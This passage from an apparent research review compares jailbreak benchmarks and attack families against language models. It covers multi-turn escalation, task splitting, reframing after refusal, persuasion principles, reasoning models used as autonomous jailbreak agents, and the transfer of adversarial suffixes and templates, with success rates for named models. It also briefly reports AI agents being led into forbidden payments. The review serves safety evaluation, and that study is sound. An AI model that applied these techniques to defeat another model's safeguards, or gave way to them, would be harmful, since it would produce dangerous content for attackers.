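Hong and colleagues then gave the saved ABJ responses to HarmBench's judge, a classifier that receives a description of the harmful behaviour along with each response. The classifier marked 3% to 18% of the responses as harmful, depending on the helper, when the description was the original request, and 83% to 94% when it was the full attack prompt. GPT-4.1 mini, given only the responses, marked 27% to 61% as harmful.

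None of these figures is clearly right. A judge given the attack prompt may rate a harmless response as harmful because the prompt sounds sinister. A judge given only the original request with the response may miss a harmful answer to a reworded version of that request. A judge given only the response can't check whether it answers the request. Hong and colleagues used the response-only judge for their main results and have not yet checked any of the three against human labels.

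The choice of judge can change how results rank as well as the scores themselves. Vicuna ranked first of the four helper models under two of the judges, but third when the HarmBench classifier was given the attack prompt.

### Where the two benchmarks agree and clash

Security Cube and PromptSecurity share seven attacks, and each also includes a translation attack. The table compares their mean success rates in percent, without added defences.

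| Attack | Security Cube, ten models | PromptSecurity, six commercial models | PromptSecurity, five open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6 | 32.2 | 27.5 |
| Request written as code | 54.6 | 39.2 | 38.4 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2 | 43.0 | 84.6 |
| PAIR | 50.2 | 10.0 | 27.4 |
| Persuasion | 48.6 | 6.2 | 14.0 |
| Reversed text | 41.5 | 33.8 | 53.0 |
| Translation | 29.7 | 9.0 | 18.4 |
| DrAttack | 25.6 | 17.2 | 20.0 |

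Translation attacks rank near the bottom in both benchmarks, while code attacks work fairly well on commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted most attacks in Security Cube, but 79.5% of ReNeLLM's disguised tasks succeeded against it. Similarly, 68% of CodeChameleon's programming tasks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in the other benchmark. Both of these 2025 Anthropic models seem to have been vulnerable to requests hidden inside another task.

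The overall order of these eight attacks is only loosely similar in Security Cube and on the commercial models in PromptSecurity. The rank correlation is about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

The results conflict most clearly for PAIR, probably because of its settings. In PromptSecurity it logged an average of 1.0 call per request, so it seems to have hardly ever retried after a refusal. Its 10% success rate there is closer to that of a single rewritten prompt than to that of the full attack. The persuasion attack also logged one call per request in PromptSecurity. In Security Cube, however, it averaged about 13,800 tokens on Llama 3 8B, 15 times as many as CodeAttacker, which suggests that it tried many versions.

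The low scores for translation also call for caution, because Hong and colleagues translated requests into Spanish and French, which safety training is likely to cover well. Their result provides little evidence about the rare languages that worked so well on small models in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

GPTFuzzer's results on Llama models are harder to reconcile. It succeeded on 23% of requests to Llama 3 8B in Security Cube and on 90% to Llama 3.1 8B in PromptSecurity. The models are closely related, and PromptSecurity's limit of ten queries should have made the attack weaker. The choice of requests explains some of the difference. Half of those in PromptSecurity were ones that models often answer anyway, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 41% of the full set with no attack. PromptSecurity's judge may explain more of it, since it counted any potentially harmful response as a success. Security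 Cube reports no success rates for plain requests, so readers can't tell how much of the 23% was due to GPTFuzzer.

The models' release dates matter too. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 lower the PromptSecurity averages for commercial models, and Security Cube includes no models as recent. But the developer seems to matter at least as much. GPT-4.1, which came out after every commercial model in Security Cube, gave harmful answers to 38.9% of attacked requests on average, compared with 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

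### Tests on models from 2026

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the newest comparison of attack families. A response counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful. The table gives success rates in percent.

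| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting, some requests only) | 7.7 | 4.7 | not tested |
| Persuasion in one message | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed encodings and role-play templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |

These rates are far below those in the two larger benchmarks, and the attack families rank differently. Fixed disguises, including ciphers and a well-known role-play template, have by far the lowest rates.

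The table counts attempts, which makes the gap between TAP and the fixed disguises look larger than it is. Franco tried six fixed disguises on each of the 7,826 requests and counted each try separately. With 80 successes on Opus 4.8, the disguises together broke at most about 1% of the requests. TAP broke 8.5%, so its success rate was at least eight times as high per request, compared with 50 times per attempt. TAP also had several tries at each request, while each fixed disguise had one.

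The fixed disguises tested did not include CodeChameleon or ReNeLLM, which had worked well on earlier Claude models. The results therefore show that Anthropic's 2026 models resist simple, well-known disguises, but not how they would do against more elaborate ones. A single method in the comparison can also belong to more than one of the usual attack families. TAP's attacker model can invent a role-play or a false professional purpose, so a successful TAP attack may also be a role-play jailbreak.

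Franco's results, like PromptSecurity's, are sensitive to the choice of helpers and judges. The attacks on Fable 5.1 came some months after the others and used a newer attacker model, which may have raised their success rates. The newer attacker can't explain all the differences, since TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Which model looks weakest depends on how many of the five judges must rate an attack as successful. If one is enough, Opus 4.8 has the highest combined success rate for TAP and persuasion, at 10.4% against 9.9% for Fable 5.1. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1 has the highest, at 4.1% against 1.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 looks the most robust under every rule, partly because it returned no text for 44% of the prompts. Among the prompts that each model answered, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable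 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1.

Other companies' models show a similar gap between adaptive and fixed attacks. *aiXamine* (2026), a broader safety benchmark, scores models' resistance to attacks out of 100. Gemini 3 scored 96 against ciphers but 20 against PAIR, and Grok 4.1 scored 97 and 38. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which scored 97 and 75, and for Claude 4.5, which scored nearly 100 and 96. These figures support the view that PAIR scored so poorly in PromptSecurity because it hardly ever made a second attempt.

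Fixed attacks can still work on some recent models when an attacker combines them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 random combinations from 67 techniques, including role-play, encodings, document completion and appeals to authority, and tested the same combinations on each model in June and July 2026. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal combinations on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

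Timm and colleagues used at most one encoding or similar transformation in each combination, because they found that stacking several tended to produce prompts the model could not read. The same problem causes much of the suppression in PromptSecurity, and it limits what an attacker can gain by stacking such transformations.

Random combinations also allow a better comparison of techniques than the averages in the older benchmarks. Because the other ingredients vary at random, the difference in success rate between combinations with and without a technique estimates what that technique adds. On Grok and Gemini, some techniques raised the success rate in every area, while others raised it in some areas and barely changed or lowered it in others. Timm and colleagues withheld the techniques' names from these results, so readers can't use the results to rank the attack families.

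## Persuasion and attacks over several turns

Most of the attacks in these benchmarks put the whole request into one message. ActorBreaker, which spreads it over a conversation, had the second-highest average success rate in Security Cube.

Conversation helps an attacker partly because each message can look harmless on its own, like the reader's question about alibis. The attacker also sees every reply and can change course after a refusal. The model's earlier answers also influence its later ones, because they become part of the text it continues. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MT-JailBench* that by the time the harmful request becomes explicit, the model may already have accepted some of the attacker's assumptions or written material that makes a refusal less likely.

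They add that many safety mechanisms work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly. Safety training probably consists mostly of short exchanges, which would give a model few examples of refusing a request built up over ten messages.

### Ways to use a conversation

Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and makes each new one a little more specific. Crescendo is the best-known attack of this kind. An attacker can also split a task by asking for the parts in separate messages and assembling the answers. For example, the chatbot might describe each suspect's movements in turn without naming the culprit.

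In reframing, the user presents a request differently after the model refuses it. For example, they might say that the question is for a book club, or ask for a summary of the last chapter instead. In a persona attack, the user gives the model or themselves a role and keeps that role throughout the conversation. Persuasion applies social pressure that works on people, such as flattery or a claim of authority, in one message or across many.

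There is some evidence that models may register the harm in these conversations and answer anyway. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, compared the hidden states of three small open models during harmful and harmless conversations. The two became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on, and were easiest to distinguish when the model received the full history. The direction that separated harmful from harmless conversations was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal.

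Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages may simply state the harmful aim more openly. They did not alter the hidden states to see whether the models' behaviour changed. They cite an earlier study of Crescendo that examined the model's replies instead of the attacker's messages. In that study, the model's internal representation of its final reply moved closer to those of harmless text as the conversation got longer. Both findings could be true if a model represents the user's aim as harmful but treats its own answer as acceptable.

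### Cisco's paired tests

Cisco has run the broadest comparisons of single-prompt attacks and attacks over a conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models. They also attacked the models in conversations that averaged five to ten turns, using 96 harmful goals and five strategies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, wrote the attacker's messages and judged the replies.

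Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time on average, and attacks over a conversation succeeded 64.2% of the time. The rate for conversations ranged from 25.9% on Gemma 3 1B to 92.8% on Mistral Large 2. Chang and colleagues say conversations raised the success rate two- to tenfold, but the ratio in their figures is 1.7 for Gemma and reaches its maximum of 8.5 for Phi-4.

They suggest that the increase was smaller for Gemma because Google put more emphasis on safety than some other developers. But Gemma 3 1B was by far the smallest model they tested, with about a billion parameters, so it may have been worse at following a long conversation or at producing an answer that the judge would count as harmful.

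*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) repeated the comparison on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks. Across the models, success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows the results for nine of the models, in percent.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
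|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

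A model that resists single prompts can still be fairly weak against attacks spread over several turns. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed almost equally on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often against multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 13% to 16% of the time against the four other Claude models that Cisco tested. Small differences between the Claude models mean little, because with about 466 attacks, a rate near 11% has a margin of error of about 3 points.

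The Nova results are odd because the best multi-turn attacker should never do worse than the best single-turn one, since it can always send one strong prompt and stop. Cisco used different prompts in its two tests, and had chosen many of the single-turn ones because they worked well. Attacks on Nova probably succeeded less often over several turns because the single-turn prompts suited those models unusually well, not because conversation makes them safer. The choice of prompts may also explain part of the increase on other models.

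#### The model matters more than the strategy

On the open models, the five strategies had almost the same average success rate. Mistral Large 2 had the highest rate for every strategy and Gemma 3 1B the lowest.

| Strategy | Mean of eight open models | Gemma 3 1B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity and misdirection | 65.7 | 30.6 | 94.8 |
| Splitting the task | 65.4 | 25.5 | 95.0 |
| Reframing after a refusal | 65.1 | 32.6 | 89.2 |
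| Gradual escalation | 63.7 | 23.9 | 92.7 |
| Role-play and personas | 61.7 | 19.8 | 92.4 |

On the closed models, average success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the strategy. The ranking of strategies also varied, with role-play last on the open models and first on the closed ones.

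The five strategies may differ in effectiveness despite their similar averages. On the open models, a single older attacker model carried out all five, and it may have written similar conversations regardless of the strategy it was given. With a stronger attacker, the results might differ more.

The setting a customer chooses can matter as much as the model. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn attack success rate by 45 points, from 88.3% to 43.5%, but its single-prompt rate by only 10 points. This benefit is larger than Ri and colleagues' tests of small open reasoning models would suggest. However, Ri and colleagues also checked whether their models still answered harmless requests. Conley and Chang, who tested Grok, report no such check, so it might have become more cautious in general. Grok was also the only model they tested with reasoning both on and off.

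Cisco has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a security product called AI Defense. Its summary of the study argues that companies need protection outside the model. Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions and content filters that a finished product might add, so some successful attacks might fail against a real chatbot. The successes also vary in seriousness, since the test categories include murder as well as branded content and attempts to extract a model's instructions.

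### How much comes from extra tries

An attacker gets ten chances at a harmful answer in a ten-message conversation but only one with a single prompt. Some of the apparent advantage of conversation may therefore come from the extra attempts.

*AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated multi-turn attack, shows how large this effect could be. The attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time over five. Five separate single prompts, each with an independent 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so repeated tries alone could account for the improvement.

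The table applies the same calculation to Cisco's open models. The last two columns show the chance that at least one of five or ten independent single prompts would succeed, given each model's measured single-prompt success rate. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Five independent tries | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 71 | 92 |
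| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 87.0 | 60 | 84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7 | 86.2 | 49 | 74 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1 | 79.7 | 63 | 86 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 28 | 48 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 7.4 | 48.4 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.4 | 39.7 | 28 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 25.9 | 56 | 81 |

On average, five tries would give 48% and ten would give 71%, compared with the measured 64%. For the closed models, about five independent tries would be enough to explain the rise for Claude Opus 4.5, seven for Gemini 3 Pro and ten for GPT-5.4.

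These figures are probably higher than repeated prompts could achieve, because some requests are much harder than others. The single prompts and the conversations also had different aims. The calculation shows only that Cisco's results don't rule out extra tries as the main cause.

Some evidence suggests that conversation itself helps attacks succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single prompts on the same harmful aims, with one attempt each, and conversations succeeded more often. However, the single prompts all came from one attack program, and a stronger program might have narrowed the difference. The benchmark's closer analysis also focuses on the categories where single prompts had done worst, where any second method would probably look better.

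By contrast, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* that single-message attacks succeeded more often than two-message attacks. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model against each of five open models, with one version learning to send a single message and another to send two. The single-message attackers succeeded 77% of the time on average, and the two-message attackers 35%. The two-message version did slightly better on Mistral 7B and far worse on the other four models.

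This doesn't show that conversation protects a model. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer attacks are harder to learn because the program has to work out which message led to a success. Its starting model may also have tended to produce direct requests rather than indirect ones. The two-message version did better on all five targets in a different task, which was to make a model forget a user's stated preferences.

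Comparisons between multi-turn attacks also depend on how many interactions each attack is allowed. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions per request and then with up to ten. Under the lower limit, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target, while Crescendo's hardly changed. Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81% to 46%.

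The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. One that escalates in small steps succeeded on 71% of the requests to GPT-5 according to the attack's own judge, but on only 12% when three judges had to agree. The best attack on GPT-5 reached 25% under both the smaller budget and the three-judge rule.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped the attacks' components and found that the method of writing messages made the largest difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that did best under the strict conditions, both write each message after seeing the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Adapting to replies therefore seems to help, although this comparison alone can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the attacks.

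Spreading an attack over several turns may matter less than what those turns contain. *M2S* (2025) condenses human-written jailbreak conversations into single prompts and reports that these can work about as well as the original conversations. If so, the conversation partly serves to find a persuasive context that an attacker can then reuse in one message.

The gain from using several turns can also come mostly from a single technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make forbidden payments. Across six kinds of attack at the middle difficulty levels, single messages caused 10 forbidden transfers and conversations caused 130. One kind of attack, which relied on forged receipts, caused 112 of those 130, and the other five barely benefited from the extra turns. Payments are a narrow case, and a forbidden transfer isn't quite the same as a harmful answer,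 but an average increase over many attacks could easily hide the same pattern.

None of these studies directly tests how much the conversation itself helps, which would require giving single prompts as many fresh tries as a conversation has messages, so the size of that benefit is uncertain. An attacker may not care, since a real conversation provides the extra tries anyway. The difference matters more to a developer because limiting repeated attempts would help against attacks that succeed by chance, while a model misled by accumulated context has to learn to judge the conversation as a whole.

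### Human persuasion techniques

Researchers can study persuasion separately from the number of tries by changing only the persuasive part of a prompt. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they compared a persuasive prompt with a control prompt intended to be similar in length and tone. They ran each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total.

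Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the results by principle, in percent.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | consistency with an earlier, smaller step | 47 | 83 |
| Unity | a shared identity | 23 | 45 |
| Social proof | what other people do | 57 | 76 |
| Authority | deference to an expert | 25 | 35 |
| Scarcity | limited time or supply | 54 | 63 |
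| Liking | praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | returning a favour | 24 | 31 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the overall effect is unlikely to come from one company's training. But Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the effect of a principle depended heavily on how they worded it.

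Of the seven persuasion principles, commitment is the closest to a multi-turn attack. The model first answers an easier, related question and then receives the real one. In the published example, the control prompt asks the real question immediately, so the persuasive version has an extra exchange as well as an appeal to consistency. The earlier answer also gives the model an example to continue. Excluding commitment lowers the average increase from 16 points to about 12.

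The researchers also chose substances for which the models complied with some requests and refused others. This made the effect easier to measure, since persuasion can't raise a compliance rate that is already 100% and may not raise one that is at zero. The 16 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much persuasion would raise compliance with requests that models firmly refuse. In the 2026 tests of Anthropic's larger models, persuasion in a single message succeeded on less than 8% of requests.

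Persuasion had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by the same group, where it raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. That model was smaller and didn't reason before answering, and the experiment included an easier request, to insult the user. The newer models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, which may have reduced the effect.

Meincke and colleagues think that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that training with human feedback then rewards agreeable behaviour. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A request from a known expert is more likely to be legitimate than the same request from a stranger, so a model that considers who is asking will comply with the expert more often. The experiment can't show whether a model complied because of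 pressure or because it accepted a false account of the user's purpose.

### Reasoning models as persuaders

A model can do the persuading instead of a person. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, told four reasoning models to get other models to comply with harmful requests in ten turns. The study used nine target models and 70 requests, covering subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and poison. The targets saw the attackers' messages but not their planning. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

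The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests receiving the top score at least once. Each request was tried once with each of the 36 pairs of attacker and target, for ten turns each time. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often one attacker breaks one model.

The separate rates for attackers and targets are more informative, but they also count a request as a success if any one of several attacker-target pairings succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one of the nine targets for 90% of the requests. The rate was 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. The next table shows, for each target, the share of requests for which at least one of the four attackers got the top score.

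| Target | Requests with a top-scoring answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

As in Cisco's tests, results varied enormously between targets. Even for cybercrime, the most successful category, fewer than 8% of all replies reached the top score.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they sent the requests directly, and the weakest target gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them, compared with 90% under attack, although each direct request had one try instead of up to 40 messages. In the second, they replaced the attackers with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and only four of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential for these attacks.

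That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The second control covered only ten requests, so four top-scoring replies could mean that attacks succeeded on as many as four of the ten. The average harm score, which is a fairer comparison, was 0.89 with DeepSeek-V3 and 1.85 with DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model was clearly better, but by less than the headline rates suggest. Reasoning was also not enough on its own, since Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker.

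The attackers used flattery or tried to build rapport in 85% of their messages, and presented the request as educational or as research in 69%. These frequencies don't show how well the techniques work, and praise was among the weakest persuasion principles in the Wharton experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Most of the techniques came from the researchers' instructions. When the attackers were given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, they didn't seem able to succeed, so they were less independent than the paper's title suggests.

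Even so, anyone with access to such a model and a suitable set of instructions could run these attacks without writing the messages. The attacking models' safety training sometimes interfered. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes detected that it had obtained harmful material and withdrew from the conversation, while Grok 3 Mini kept sending requests for more detail.

Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a simple defence, adding to every message a fixed reminder to refuse if any earlier message had sought something harmful. In a test on ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring answer with the reminder in place. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6. This suggests that the targets could often recognise a harmful conversation when prompted to review it. The researchers didn't measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would also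 cut short.

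## Do jailbreaks found on one model work on others?

An attacker can search for jailbreaks on an open-weight model running on their own computer, then send only the finished prompts to the commercial service they want to break. This works only if the jailbreaks transfer, and researchers use "transfer" to mean several different things.

Suppose a reader finds a prompt that makes one publisher's chatbot name the murderer in a novel. If the same prompt works on a rival publisher's chatbot, the prompt itself transfers. If it fails there but the same fuzzer finds another prompt that works, only the technique transfers. A prompt that also works on the first chatbot for hundreds of other novels is universal, but it may still fail on every other chatbot.

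### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the success rate of a set of prompts on a new model (the target) divided by the success rate of the same prompts on the model where the attacker found them (the source). If the prompts succeed on 50% of requests to the source and 20% of those to the target, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4.

The transfer ratio is an attack's success rate on the target model divided by its success rate on the source model. It may be above 1 only because the attack did badly on the source, so a high ratio can occur even when the attack usually fails on the target. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), GCG suffixes succeeded 9% of the time on Llama 2, the source model, and 17% of the time on GPT-4, a ratio of 1.9.

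The measured transfer rate also depends on which prompts the tester sends to the target model. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, 50 work on the source model, 20 work on the target, and 18 work on both. A tester who sends all 100 to the target reports a transfer rate of 20%, while one who sends only the 50 that worked on the source reports 36%.

### Security Cube's transfer test

For Security Cube, Xu and colleagues prepared prompts against DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then sent them to Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the table, the source rate is the attack's average on the four source models in the main benchmark. The last column divides the average transfer rate by the average source rate, whereas the published ratio is an average over pairs of models.

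| Attack | Source rate (%) | Transfer rate (%) | Published ratio | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74.3 | 43.4 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 48.1 | 35.8 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 78.5 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| ActorBreaker | 63.1 | 30.6 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 41.4 | 30.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 39.0 | 28.4 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip (reversed text) | 43.9 | 22.9 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
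| MultiJail (translation) | 30.0 | 19.2 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| CodeAttacker | 52.9 | 18.0 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DrAttack | 26.1 | 11.4 | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | 50.0 | 7.8 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Best-of-N (random edits) | 18.4 | 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| CipherChat | 29.3 | 3.7 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

DrAttack has the highest published ratio, although few of its prompts worked on the target models. It succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a few successes on other models gave a very large ratio for that source. Every ratio in the last column is below 1. Xu and colleagues attribute the high ratios to the strength of the source model, since a prompt that fails on a well-defended model may still get past a weaker one. That is probably part of the reason, but averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect.

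LLM-Adaptive transferred best. Xu and colleagues attribute this to many models' tendency to continue from an agreeable opening word. The test doesn't show whether the attack's template or its suffix transferred. Persuasion and ReNeLLM's disguised tasks don't rely on the details of any one model.

CipherChat, Flip and CodeAttacker disguise requests in a fixed way, without using the source model's responses, so their transfer rates are close to the success rates of direct attacks on the target models. CipherChat's low rate may therefore mean that small models could not read the ciphers.

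The targets were all small or mid-sized open models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Two of them were closely related to source models, which probably helped the prompts transfer. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer to the largest commercial models.

### Why GPTFuzzer's templates stopped transferring

GPTFuzzer's transfer rate of 7.8% is far below what its developers reported in 2023. They tried the five best templates from one long search on 100 new requests. Every request to ChatGPT succeeded with at least one of the five, as did more than 90% of those to Claude 2 and more than 60% of those to GPT-4.

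The search was designed to find templates that transfer. It scored each template on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna together, so a template that worked on only one of them got a low score. Because ChatGPT was part of the search, the 100% result on ChatGPT tests the templates on new requests but not on a new model.

The rates were also higher because a request counted as broken if any of five templates worked. If each template had an independent 7.8% chance of working, five would break about 33% of requests, still much less than the developers reported.

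Security Cube also had few working prompts to transfer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, because GPTFuzzer had done badly on them. But even if every transferred success came from the other two source models, where GPTFuzzer had worked on almost 90% of requests, their transfer rate would be only about 16%. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the templates' age, since developers had two more years to train their models against well-known role-play prompts.

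GPTFuzzer can still succeed on a model that resists most reused prompts if it searches on that model directly. In PromptSecurity, it searched on Qwen3 8B and succeeded on 97% of requests. In Security Cube, reused prompts succeeded on an average of 7.8% of requests across three targets. Qwen3 8B was one of those targets, so its success rate cannot have been higher than about 24%. The two benchmarks used different requests and judges, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Blocking templates found on other models therefore does not necessarily stop the fuzzer.

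### Token suffixes since 2023

The idea that jailbreaks transfer widely comes in large part from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which introduced GCG. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates in percent.

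| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

These results were striking because a search had produced the strings without ever testing them on the closed models. But transfer was already uneven, and nearly every attempt failed on Claude 2. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight responses to each prompt, so the attack in the last row had up to 32 chances per request.

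The same experiments gave stronger evidence that suffixes can be universal across requests. A suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B, and another worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2 7B. In these cases the attacker had white-box access to the target, so the suffixes did not have to transfer between models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models and found that suffixes from one model sometimes worked on another but often didn't. Models trained on people's preferences between responses were extremely hard to jailbreak this way, while models fine-tuned only on example answers were much easier. Their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, was first released in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

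Many of the suffixes were universal in the sense used here, despite the paper's original title. Most of those that Meade and colleagues optimised on the fine-tuned models also worked on new harmful requests from five domains. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Mistral 7B, where a suffix optimised for one request worked on unrelated requests 51% of the time.

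Later tests also found that transfer was very uneven. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, then tried them, without images, on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same underlying language model.

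The choice of requests also matters. When Wertheizer and colleagues tested suffixes from 20 source models on Mistral 7B, about 36% succeeded. In a second test with HarmBench requests and five source models, 11.8% succeeded.

Newer commercial models seem much harder to attack with suffixes developed on small open models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven other models. They succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, suffixes made for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time and universal ones 7.7%. These were prompt injections, so the rates for harmful requests could differ.

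*SlotGCG* (2026) reports more favourable results for suffix attacks. It places optimised tokens at several positions in a request instead of only at the end. Tokens optimised on Vicuna 7B transferred at least as well as the original 2023 suffixes. The experiment follows the 2023 protocol, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about the newest commercial models.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes succeeded less often on larger open models, even when they were optimised directly on those models.

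### When two models share a weakness

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model. The prompt succeeded on the target model if at least one of its ten responses there scored 0.5 or higher.

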